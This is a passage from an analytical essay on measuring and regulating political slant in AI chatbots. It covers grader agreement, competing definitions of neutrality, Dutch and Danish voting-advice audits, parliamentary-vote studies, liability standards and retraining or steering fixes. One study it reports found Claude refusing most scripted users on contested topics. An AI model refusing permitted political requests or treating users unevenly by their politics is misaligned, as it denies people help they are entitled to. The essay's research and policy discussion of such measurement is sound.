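A left-leaning grader might treat a left-leaning reply as ordinary and fail to report it, but the opposite error is also possible. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models classifying news articles frequently labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content. A grader that made the same mistakes with chatbot replies would find a left lean in neutral text and miss strongly right-wing text. A tribunal therefore cannot assume that grader error favours either the developer or the accuser.

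Test designers usually respond with agreement statistics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, which sounds reassuring. But both graders call most pairs even-handed, so they would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If each grader calls 90 percent of pairs even-handed, they would agree by chance in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of cases. With observed agreement of 92 percent, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Anthropic reports 0.55 and calls it moderate agreement, but warns that kappa is hard to interpret when one verdict is so common. It prefers to compare the graders with people, who agreed only 85 percent of the time in a similar exercise. That comparison shows that the models are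 more consistent than people, but two graders trained on similar text could consistently make the same mistake.

In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, differ most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply acknowledged that the issue is complex but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Neither reading is absurd, but Meta's score depends on which one the tester adopts.

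IssueBench's grader also made mistakes, usually by confusing the categories "only" and "mostly". It scored 0.77 against human labels, where 1 is perfect, and 0.88 when the researchers merged those categories. It almost never confused a text in favour with a text against. The results are therefore better evidence of which side a model favours than of how strongly it favours that side.

*Poli-Bias*, which tested how models treat countries in conflict, used better checks. Its grader came from a company whose models were not being tested, and it graded each pair of replies twice, in opposite orders. The study then repeated the grading with a second model, hid the countries' names from both graders in a subset of pairs, and had two people rate 50 pairs without seeing the graders' scores. Hiding the names made little difference, which suggests that the graders were not simply favouring certain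 countries. This check would be harder to apply to domestic politics, since an argument about abortion reveals its side even without party names.

*Poli-Bias* also includes fictional countries as a control, because models are somewhat inconsistent even when politics plays no part. Anthropic's test could use a similar control, such as paired requests to argue for cats and for dogs. If a model failed 8 percent of those pairs, a failure rate of 11 percent on political pairs would be weak evidence of slant. A tester could check the grader for political bias by having Democrats and Republicans label a sample of replies and seeing whether the grader's errors favour one side.

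### One question, several verdicts

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked the models whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from Alibaba recommended abolition because execution allows no second chance. It called human life "always valuable" and did not mention victims' families or the possibility of deterrence. Raters perceived the answer as left-leaning. The answer would also fail a test of balance because it gives only one side's arguments. But it is calm and insults no one, so it would pass a test of tone alone.

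Other answers to the same question could produce different combinations. The verdicts in this table are illustrative, and all the entries for perceived lean except the first are guesses about how raters would react.

| Answer | Perceived lean | Balance of arguments | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a calm case for abolition only | Left | Fail | Pass |
| Gives both cases fairly, then recommends abolition | Probably left | Pass | Pass |
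| Gives both cases at equal length but mocks supporters of execution | Probably left | Pass | Fail |
| Says only that people disagree | Probably neutral | Unclear, as it gives no arguments | Pass |

The second answer shows a gap in the Post's method. A reader commenting on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* imagines a model that always mentions both sides and always chooses the left-wing policy. The Post would count all of that model's answers as balanced. OpenAI's grader should detect the slant, because stating political opinions is one of the five faults it checks for.

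The fourth answer would please a reader looking for bias but not one who wanted help. OpenAI would probably count it as a refusal. Anthropic's test cannot score any of these answers alone, because it compares pairs of replies.

If the parties can choose a measure after reading the answers, an accuser can often find one that the model fails and a developer can often find one that it passes. A rule therefore has to name the behaviour it covers. Perceived lean is especially relevant when a developer has promised neutrality in its advertising, because deception law is concerned with how customers understand a claim.

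### Where the rankings agree

Three of the tests compare major commercial chatbots from several companies. All three rate Google's models among the less slanted and OpenAI's models as more slanted than Google's.

| Test | Less slanted | More slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived slant, 2025 | Google, DeepSeek | OpenAI, then xAI |
| Anthropic's paired prompts, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | Llama 4, then GPT-5 |
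| The Post's left-only answers, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5, then DeepSeek V4 Pro |

The tests disagree about other companies. Raters perceived xAI's models as the second most slanted to the left, yet Grok 4 came second for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. DeepSeek's models looked neutral to raters in 2025, but the Post found mostly left-only answers a year later. The companies had released new models in between, so some of these differences may reflect real changes in the models.

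Different measures within one test can also produce different rankings. Anthropic found that Llama 4 scored thirty points below Grok 4 on even-handedness, but the two models acknowledged opposing views almost equally often, at 31 and 34 percent.

IssueBench gives little basis for ranking the models it tested, because their replies were so similar. The largest average difference between any two models was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clearest exceptions concerned Chinese politics, where Alibaba's Qwen was less critical than the others. IssueBench could therefore support a claim that models in general leaned toward Democratic positions in 2024, but not a claim that one developer did noticeably worse than its competitors.

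Questionnaires can also lead to different conclusions about a company than written answers do. The Blaze's *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* reports that an engineer gave each model the PCT at least five times in 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came out furthest left of the mainstream models. The Gemini model that did so well in the Post's test was a different one, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But a regulator would start with Google if it relied on that questionnaire and with OpenAI if it relied on the Post's written answers.

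Someone would have to run several tests on the same model versions in the same month to tell whether results differ because of the tests or the versions. Until then, the three tests' agreement about Google and OpenAI is the most useful result, because they used different prompts and graders. But that agreement is about rank, and a model can rank last in a group whose members all lean only slightly.

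## What the answers are compared with

A tribunal needs a reference point, not just a ranking, to decide whether a developer broke a rule. The third premise holds only if the test and the rule use the same reference point. OMB did not define "neutral", and test designers have each chosen a reference point that suits their method. At least six are possible, and the verdict on ordinary questions can change depending on which one is used.

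### Six possible reference points

The centre of a questionnaire is the easiest point of comparison to use. It takes no work to find and stays in the same place, so researchers can compare old models with new ones. But the questionnaire's writers decide where the centre falls, and no single position suits every country. In Britain, both the Conservatives and Labour support a universal, tax-funded health service. In the United States, that policy belongs to the left of the Democratic Party. A questionnaire that counts support for it as left-wing would treat a view shared by both main British parties as slant, while one that leaves the issue out would miss a real lean in answers to Americans.

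A regulator could instead survey each country's adults and use their average opinion. This solves the health-care problem and has some democratic appeal. Hall's method is similar, since it relies on how ordinary people perceive the answers. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that when he and his coauthors prompted models to make their answers more neutral, more users trusted the answers.

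However, the average citizen is a poor guide to facts. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is the main cause of global warming, but most Republicans in American polls have not accepted this. The average opinion therefore falls between accepting the evidence and rejecting it, so a model that reports the evidence correctly will appear to lean left. The developer could remove this "slant" only by making the model less accurate, which would violate the truth-seeking principle in Trump's order. The same would happen in the other direction with any fact that most Democrats get wrong.

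Equal distance from the main parties seems a fair standard in a two-party country, and parties leave a public record of their positions, but those positions can change. Republicans became much friendlier to tariffs under Trump, so a model that kept giving the same free-trade answers ended up further from them. It would be odd if a developer could breach its duty because a party changed its platform. In countries with many parties, someone also has to decide which ones to include.

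The researcher Jonathan Stray proposes judging answers by people's approval instead of party positions. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, an answer is neutral under his proposal if it represents each side fairly and the same percentage of people on each side approve of it. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval". Approval presumably has to be as high as possible as well as equal, because otherwise an empty answer that 10 percent of each side likes would pass. This standard might work well for abortion but would work badly for global warming, where an accurate answer would probably please more Democrats than Republicans.

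If the standard is equal space for both sides, nobody has to locate a political centre. A grader can count the arguments in one reply, as the Post did, or compare two replies, as Anthropic did. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, describe a broader form, in which the model presents every reasonable viewpoint. They borrow the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague, so a developer or regulator has to decide which views qualify. They also warn of "both-sidesism", which gives weak claims the same standing as strong ones. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, a reply that gives each side three paragraphs would meet the equal-space standard but badly mislead the parent.

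Refusing to take sides is most attractive when the question is how to vote. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that in March 2026 Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice. Erikson thinks the ban goes too far, because chatbots could help people who know too little about politics to get much from a party platform or a conventional voting aid.

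Refusals also have drawbacks outside elections. Fisher and colleagues point out that a model that avoids political subjects might fail to tell members of a minority what their rights are. If it declines one side's requests more often than the other's, the refusals themselves create a slant. Even a bland fact can look like a position. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30 percent, some readers will take that as an endorsement.

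Accuracy is the only one of the six standards that works well for the climate question. It is of little use on questions of value, and Sayyed argued the same about much of what chatbots do. Checking accuracy can also miss slant in answers that contain no false statements. A model asked about the effects of immigration could list only crimes by immigrants, or only businesses they founded, and every item could be true.

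### One set of answers, three verdicts

An invented example shows how much the result depends on what the answers are compared with. A test has ten policy statements, each with one left-wing and one right-wing answer. The country has two main parties, and a survey has found which answer most citizens prefer to each statement.

| Statements | Model | Most citizens | Left party | Right party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
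| 1–2 | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| 3–6 | Left | Left | Left | Right |
| 7–8 | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| 9–10 | Right | Right | Left | Right |

If the reference point is the centre of the questionnaire, a neutral model gives five left-wing answers. This model gives six, so it leans slightly left.

Compared with the majority of citizens, the model leans right. It disagrees with the majority only on statements 7 and 8, and it gives the right-wing answer to both.

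If the reference point is equal distance from the parties, the model is neutral because it agrees with each party on six statements (1 to 6 for the left party, and 1, 2 and 7 to 10 for the right party).

Accusers on both sides could therefore bring a case over the same ten answers, and the developer would have a reasonable defence against each. More testing would not settle either case, because nobody disputes what the model said.

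The verdict is more secure for a second model that gives the left-wing answer to all ten statements. It is left of both the questionnaire's centre and the majority, and it agrees with the left party ten times but with the right party only twice. A regulator could limit findings of breach to cases like this, where the model leans the same way whichever reasonable reference point is used. The regulator would miss some slanted models but would not have to defend a single definition of neutrality.

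It would still have to decide which reference points are reasonable, and how far the model has to move may depend on which one is used. The second model gives five more left-wing answers than a model at the questionnaire's centre would, but only two more than the majority of citizens would. A rule that requires a developer to correct the slant "fully" therefore needs a single reference point.

### Whether there is an unaltered model to return to

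One apparent solution is to use the model before anyone adjusted it as the neutral baseline. Slant would then be whatever the developer added, and correcting it would mean removing it. The FTC's language about suppressing accuracy and steering outputs suggests a similar approach.

*Comments* (2026), by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues against it in support of the groups' free-speech objections to the FTC's proposal. The argument begins with the base model, which is "accurate" in the strict technical sense if its predictions match the patterns in its training text. But that text is a partial record of how people use language, so a model can match it without describing the world correctly.

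A base model may also keep producing text after it has answered, so customers could not use it as it is, and post-training always involves choices. The groups quote David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who argue that even a representative sample of raters would reproduce the norms and biases of their society at the time. Neither version of the model is a neutral starting point, because the base model reflects its training text and post-training adds somebody's preferences.

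The groups compare a language model to a search engine. A single search result can be right or wrong, but calling the whole ranking "accurate" makes little sense because no single correct ranking exists.

This is a good argument against a remedy that orders a developer to restore the original model. Conservatives should not find that remedy appealing either, since Ceron and colleagues' findings about training text suggest that an "unaltered" model could well lean left.

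This problem is less serious for a duty with an outside reference point. A legislature that requires equal help for both parties' supporters can check whether a model provides it, regardless of how the model behaved at an earlier stage. The groups accept some factual standards. They would let a developer use benchmarks to support claims it already makes about its model, and they think the law might one day require developers to publish results on well-established benchmarks. For now they consider the research too weak for such a requirement, partly because benchmark designers often fail to define what they are measuring or use contested definitions. Benchmarks for political slant have this problem because they lack a defined reference point.

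### Neutrality by degrees

*Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), takes the middle position that complete political neutrality is impossible but that developers can approximate it. The brief summarizes the paper by Fisher and colleagues, which gives several reasons for thinking complete neutrality is impossible.

Some argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point. Moderate views are still political, because people who hold them favour some policies over others. Silence is not neutral either, because it tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone ranks equally highly.

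An attempt at neutrality is also difficult to judge, whether the test is the answer's effects, which nobody can know in full, or the speaker's intention, which nobody can see directly. A no-intent rule avoids the second problem, but it makes the choice of reference point more important, because the accuser has only the outputs as evidence.

There are also technical obstacles. Training text and human feedback contain biases. Answers also vary from one run to the next, so a model could be neutral on average and still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

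Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that a person can be more or less neutral, and describe eight ways developers can still move closer to neutrality. Four apply to a single answer: refusing, giving related information without answering directly, presenting all reasonable views, and labelling the answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system, and the last is to have many systems with different biases available.

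Restaurant inspectors also work with an ideal that nobody reaches. No kitchen is perfectly clean, and they still fail dirty ones. But inspectors broadly agree on which of two kitchens is cleaner, and the eight approximations do not always give a matching ranking of two models. What Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality requires roughly the same answer whatever the model knows about the user:

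M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

One approach requires a model to give the same answer to a question when background information changes, such as the user's location in Texas or California. Another, reflective neutrality, gives liberal users a liberal system and conservative users a conservative one. A model that changes its answer for a user who says they are conservative fails under the first approach and succeeds under the second.

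"Approximate neutrality" is too loose to serve as a legal standard by itself, because a developer accused of violating one approximation could reply that it was pursuing another. It becomes workable if the rule specifies which approximation applies to each kind of question, or requires the developer to specify this publicly before testing.

Fisher and colleagues sketch such a scheme as a decision tree. It works for a simple request such as where to vote, but they concede that it struggles with whether human activity causes climate change, because people disagree about how to classify that question. The model should give the scientific answer if the developer treats the question as factual, and present both sides if the developer treats it as a political dispute. Much of the disagreement about slant would therefore become disagreement about how to classify questions.

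### How courts and broadcasting regulators manage

A defender of the duty can reply that the law already enforces vague standards of impartiality. To decide whether a tribunal seemed biased, English judges ask what a fair-minded and informed observer would think. Courts disqualify judges under this test even though nobody has measured such an observer's opinions.

Broadcasting offers a closer comparison. Ofcom, the British media regulator, requires broadcasters to treat political controversies with "due impartiality". Under its Broadcasting Code, "due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so broadcasters do not have to give every view equal time or include every argument. On major controversies, they must include a suitably wide range of significant views and give each its due weight, either within one programme or across several that are clearly linked.

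Ofcom applies the code to particular broadcasts. Its staff assess a complaint, watch the recording and, if they open an investigation, ask the broadcaster to respond. They consider the subject, the type of programme and channel, and what the audience was likely to expect. Ofcom then publishes a decision that explains which views were missing or got too little weight. It does not score the channel on a left-right scale, and it does not have to prove the broadcaster intended to favour one side.

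In 2019 Ofcom fined the Russian state-funded channel RT £200,000 over seven programmes from the previous spring, several of them about the Salisbury poisonings or the war in Syria. The case was partly about what the programmes should be compared with. Ofcom judged whether RT's own programmes had given opposing views enough weight. RT argued in court that Ofcom should have considered the dominant account in the rest of the British media, since viewers would already know it. The High Court rejected RT's challenge in 2020, and the Court of Appeal did the same in 2021.

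The comparison with Ofcom shows that a regulator can find a breach without an agreed zero point. It offers much less support for relying on benchmark scores, because Ofcom reads the content closely and gives reasons for its decision in each case. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be a panel that examined a sample of real conversations, heard the developer's explanation and published its reasoning. A benchmark could help such a panel decide which subjects to sample.

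Chatbots are also harder to supervise this way. A television programme is the same for every viewer, and the broadcaster keeps a recording. A chatbot produces a different answer in each private conversation, and a user who gets a one-sided reply may never see the replies others get. Impartiality across a series of programmes has no obvious counterpart for chatbots, unless the law assumes that the same user will return to the subject.

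### Tasks that come with an answer key

A tester can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the model a task with a right answer. For example, to test voting advice without deciding which party deserves to win, the tester can invent a voter, list the voter's views and check whether the chatbot names the party whose positions best match those views.

The University of Amsterdam (2025) describes a survey in which 17.2 percent of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9 percent of those aged 55 and over. This makes the second premise easier to satisfy here than with a questionnaire.

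The Dutch data protection authority, which also supervises AI, ran such a test before the parliamentary election of October 2025. According to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the authority used 1,500 fictitious voter profiles and asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot for the three parties that best matched each. Firstpost reports that it based the profiles on established Dutch voting aids. The authority compared the chatbots with two of these aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, which match a user's answers to the parties' known positions.

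The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's *AP warns* (2025) reports that the same two parties came first in more than 56 percent of cases, and in more than 80 percent for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the far-right PVV at 30 percent and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA at 25 percent. Erikson counts 15 parties in the study, so if the profiles had been spread evenly, any two parties would have come first in about 13 percent of cases.

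An uneven set of profiles could produce a high figure without any fault in the chatbots. But it cannot explain why some parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first even when a profile matched their positions exactly. A different way of matching voters to parties might change the right answer for borderline profiles, but is unlikely to change it for exact matches.

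The authority had good evidence that these chatbots gave bad voting advice. It is less clear whether the evidence showed slant, because the two favoured parties are on opposite sides. A regulator who subtracted recommendations for GroenLinks-PvdA from those for the PVV would find a lean of only 5 points to the right, which badly understates the problem. The chatbots mostly sent left-leaning voters to one party and right-leaning voters to the other, and recommended the parties in between too little. A rule against leaning to one side might not cover this, although a rule requiring accurate voting advice would.

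According to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*, the authority stressed that the chatbots were not deliberately biased and that the faults followed from how they work. The study is therefore a useful model for a rule that does not require intent, since it identifies a fault in the output without relying on the developer's purpose.

### The municipal follow-up

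The authority repeated the exercise before the municipal elections of March 2026 and added Claude. Many Dutch towns have parties that stand only locally. The news agency ANP's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP* reports that these parties won 36 percent of the vote at the previous elections but made up 1 percent of the chatbots' first choices.

Here the answers are compared with a vote share, which shows how popular local parties are, not how often they best match a given profile, so 36 percent is not strictly the right answer. For example, if voters choose local parties because they know the candidates, a matching exercise might recommend those parties less often than people vote for them. The gap between 1 and 36 percent is still too large to dismiss, especially since Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies* adds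 that the chatbots could barely name any specific local parties.

The authority suggests that training data contain less information about local parties, and that what exists is often less detailed or out of date. This probable cause has little to do with ideology. Local parties can be left-wing, right-wing or neither, so a model that ignores them all is biased against small and obscure parties without leaning left or right.

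The authority wants developers to stop chatbots from giving any advice, and by that standard the chatbots did even worse, declining to give it in only 7 percent of requests. Stricter instructions may not make the advice reliable, since a Dutch minister said in written answers to parliament that answers from AI voting aids remain unreliable even with very strict instructions (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

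### The Danish comparison

The Danish study is especially useful because it tested the models' own positions as well as their advice. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. They first asked the models to respond to statements from questionnaires that Danish voters use to compare candidates. The answers placed all of the models in the centre or to its left, close to parties such as the Social Democrats, according to the University of Copenhagen press release *Researchers*.

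Researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The candidate's own party serves as the correct answer, though it is an imperfect one because candidates sometimes disagree with their party.

The models over-recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. If their own politics had driven their advice, one would expect them to have over-recommended the Social Democrats and neighbouring parties instead. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. Those three parties are all on the right, so the pattern may show some slant, but a simple preference for the left does not fit the frequent recommendations for Liberal Alliance. A court that inferred the models' voting advice from their questionnaire scores would have been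 wrong.

### Votes in three parliaments

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used a much larger set of questions. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, with each party's votes. They told models to vote for or against each motion, with abstention as a third option for the Spanish motions. To limit the effect of persuasive wording, they showed the models only what each motion proposed, not its sponsors' reasons.

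Parliamentary records have advantages over a short questionnaire. The researchers took every motion within a period, so they could not pick convenient ones, and they did not write the propositions. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the right and far right. Rewording the prompt changed some individual votes, especially those of the smaller models, but barely affected the overall pattern.

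A record of party votes shows how each party voted, not which vote was correct, so it is not an answer key in the same sense as a voter profile. Researchers can use it to say which party a model resembles, but someone still has to decide which party or combination of parties a neutral model should resemble.

The Dutch results show that this is a practical problem. Chen and colleagues also placed the language models on two 0-to-10 scales that political scientists use to rate European parties, one economic and one for social values. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, checked it by leaving out one party at a time, and then applied it to the language models' votes. The language models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic scale and 5 to 6 on the social one. They look roughly neutral when measured from the middle of the scales, but the same votes agree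 most with those of left-wing parties such as the Socialist Party and GroenLinks-PvdA.

Neither figure is clearly the right one. The scales were fitted to parties, and a language model may combine votes in ways that no party does, so its predicted position could be misleading. Agreement could also mislead, because a model that voted for every motion would agree most with whichever party supported the most motions. If left-wing parties supported more of them, a habit of voting yes would look like a left-wing preference. A tester could check for this by including a dummy voter that always votes yes.

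Chen and colleagues' best evidence of slant comes from a second test, which uses a model's own votes when no party is named as the baseline, so nobody has to decide how it should have voted. They told the models that a particular party had proposed a motion, left the motion's text unchanged, and measured how the share of votes in favour changed. For example, if a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when the prompt names no party and 540 when it attributes the same motions to the PVV, its bias index for the PVV is (540 − 600) ÷ 1,000, or −6 percent.

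Most of the models became less willing to support motions attributed to right-wing parties, and GPT-4o mini did so strongly in all three countries. A developer could fairly reply that a party's name helps to interpret a vague motion, since "reforming asylum policy" may mean different things from different parties, but this argument is weak for specific motions. The tester also has to compare parties with one another, because Llama 2 became more favourable to motions from almost every Spanish party when the prompt named the party.

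The models in this study included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several small open models, so the results do not describe the leading chatbots of 2026, but the method is easy to repeat on newer models.

### From one task to a model's politics

Evidence from an answer key supports what Röttger and colleagues call a local claim. A regulator can say that a chatbot overlooked the Christian Democrats when it advised Dutch voters in October 2025, but cannot infer that the chatbot would write a weaker essay for a Christian Democrat or misdescribe the party's tax policy, because those tasks draw on different abilities. Bad voting advice can result from gaps in the model's information about small parties, while a weak essay is more likely to come from what the model learned about how to argue.

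Adding more tasks would support a broader claim only if their results agreed, and so far they do not. The questionnaire and the votes suggest a left lean, the Dutch advice favoured parties at both ends of the political spectrum, the Danish advice favoured parties at three different points on it, and the municipal advice disadvantaged parties with no common ideology. Averaging these results into one score for a model's politics would hide the faults that a developer could fix.

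A legislature could write the duty around particular tasks instead. For example, it could require any chatbot that gives voting advice to recommend each party about as often as voters' views match that party. This rule would have a clear reference point, and a test like the Dutch one could show directly that a chatbot had missed it. But the rule would not apply to the far larger number of political requests that have no correct answer, such as a request to explain the case for a border wall. In those cases, the accuser would still have to persuade a tribunal to accept one of the disputed reference points.

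## From a measured slant to a failure to correct it

Even if a tribunal accepts a reference point and finds that a chatbot leans left by that standard, the finding alone does not prove a breach. Under negligence, the accuser must also prove that the slant is attributable to the developer, that the developer knew or should have known about it, and that the developer failed to make a workable correction. Under strict liability, the accuser would not have to prove most of this.

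| What the accuser must show | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| The model is slanted | Yes | Yes |
| The slant is attributable to this developer | Yes | Yes |
| The developer knew or should have known | No | Yes |
| A workable correction existed | Not in principle | Yes |
| The developer failed to make it | No | Yes |
| Someone suffered harm | If the law requires it | Yes, unless a statute drops the requirement |

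The entry for a workable correction is qualified as "not in principle" because many American states, even under strict product liability, require someone who sues over a product's design to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A court that treated slant as a design defect might therefore ask for proof of a workable correction.

### Whose slant it is

Several companies can shape one answer. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, and the chatbot leans right when customers ask about taxes. Testing the model with and without the bank's system prompt would show whether the lean came from the bank's instructions. If the bank also fine-tuned the model, an investigator would need to test the version from before the fine-tuning too. The bank could have caused the lean without training on anything political, since Kamal and colleagues found that even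 neutral text can shift PCT scores.

Attribution is easier when one company trained both the base model and the chatbot. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested three model families before and after post-training, using questions from a large survey of American voters. All but one of the base models' scores were near the political centre. After post-training, all three families moved left and scored close to voters who call themselves strong Democrats.

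The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. Their answers mostly stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so the models were not just picking whichever came first. This result supports Bladon and Bent, who traced national preferences to post-training. It is hard to reconcile with Ceron and colleagues' evidence of a left lean in most base models. The disagreement barely affects attribution, because the same company chose the training text and carried out the post-training. It matters more for the remedy, because the developer needs to know which stage to change.

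### What the developer should have known

OpenAI and Anthropic publish tests of their own models, so they could hardly claim ignorance of a slant those tests detect. A company that never tests could claim ignorance more convincingly, so a law that required actual knowledge would reward companies for not testing. A "should have known" standard avoids this because it depends on what a reasonable developer would have found.

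Outside tests can also put a company on notice. After the *Washington Post* published its results in June 2026, the companies it named had reason to investigate. But a result for one model is weaker evidence of what a company knew about its next model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that each system has its own political alignment, which can change between versions.

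An update can also look like an improvement to a company that tracks only neutral answers, even if it doesn't reduce the lean. Aldahoul and colleagues had three models grade old ChatGPT answers to real users' political questions. After an update to GPT-3.5 in June 2023, the share of neutral answers rose from 75 to 86.7 percent. But the share of conservative answers fell from 8.2 to 1.9 percent, so the overall lean to the left stayed about the same.

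The developer must also have had notice of the particular kind of slant alleged. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* used scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. On contested topics, Claude refused most of these users but engaged more with conservatives, without adopting their views. A developer that tested only with anonymous questions would have missed this. Such limited testing would be hard to call careless in 2023 but much easier in late 2026, when several published studies have varied the user's politics.

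### What rival models can show

If rival companies' models lean the same way, any one company is less likely to have intended the lean. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the questions from those ChatGPT conversations to models from five other companies, based in the United States, France and China. They measured each model's lean by subtracting the percentage of conservative answers from the percentage of liberal ones. The original ChatGPT answers scored 6.3 points, and the other models ranged from 7.1 for Grok 4.1 Fast to 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. The graders agreed only modestly with one another (an average kappa of 0.38), so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, it seems unlikely that companies in three countries all set out to favour the American left.

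Gab's chatbot Arya is even stronger evidence against intent, because it leaned left even though Gab wanted the opposite. Gab says it built Arya on conservative principles, but The Decoder reports that Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones in the Post's test.

A shared lean doesn't rule out intent, though. Companies could have made similar deliberate choices, for example in their instructions to raters. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have trained Grok on other chatbots' outputs, in which case Grok could have inherited a lean that someone at another company intended. A model can also share the general lean but depart from it on one subject. In the Post's test, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on trans rights, matching Elon Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention. It is a good reason to ask xAI for documents,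 but a single answer is weak evidence of intent.

A slant shared by all AI companies does not excuse negligence either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. AI companies could similarly be at fault if they all ignored a cheap and effective way to reduce slant.

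If one model is far more balanced than the rest, that suggests correction is feasible. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the obvious example, because it gave both sides in nearly all its answers to the Post. But another test may rank a different model first. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to praise and criticise 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. They scored how similarly each model framed the two sides and how helpful its answers were. Gemini averaged 56.6 percent across the two scores, slightly below GPT-5.5 at 57.2, while Grok 4.1 Fast led the commercial models at 67.5.

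Grok 4.3, also from xAI, scored only 48.4 percent. Comparing two models from the same company is in one respect more useful to an accuser than comparing models from rivals, because xAI could not say that the more balanced model depended on another company's secrets. xAI could reply that it built the two models for different purposes.

A rival model's balance also doesn't show what was given up to achieve it. Gemini had the second-highest framing score among the commercial models, but several of the others were more helpful.

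### Whether a correction exists

Experiments that change a model and test it before and after are better evidence of feasibility. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts. Some of the prompts rewarded direct, helpful answers. The others rewarded balanced framing with this formula:

reward = r_balance × r_help

Here r_balance is highest when the answer falls midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer, and r_help depends on how useful the answer is. Suppose an answer gets 0.9 for balance and 0 for help. Multiplying the scores gives it 0, whereas adding them would give it 0.9, and the model could then learn to avoid every question.

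Training raised the model's framing score from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Its score also rose from 82 to 98 percent on Anthropic's even-handedness test, which uses quite different prompts. Phan and colleagues trained with one grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reported scores from another, GPT-5.5, to make the result harder to dismiss.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer can reduce slant without making answers less helpful, but the model is much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the tests cover only single exchanges about mostly American topics. Gemini wrote the sample answers that defined "balanced". If its left-leaning samples were more extreme than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint would be off-centre and the trained model would learn that slant. The two main scores measure balance and helpfulness, not whether the answers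 are true.

Changing the prompt, as Hall and his coauthors did, is cheaper than retraining. But when Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, the framing score rose and the helpfulness score fell at about the same rate. A developer could reasonably argue that such a prompt trades one fault for another.

Researchers can also steer a model, which means changing its internal calculations while it writes. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, compared the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, when it processed politically opposed statements. The differences gave them a direction associated with slant, v. At each step of writing, they subtracted some of that direction from the internal state h:

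h′ = h − γv, where γ = γ_max × (1 − u)

Here γ is the strength of the correction, γ_max is its upper limit, and u measures the model's uncertainty about the next word, from 0 to 1. The correction has full strength when the model assigns all the probability to one word (u = 0) and disappears when it assigns every word the same probability (u = 1).

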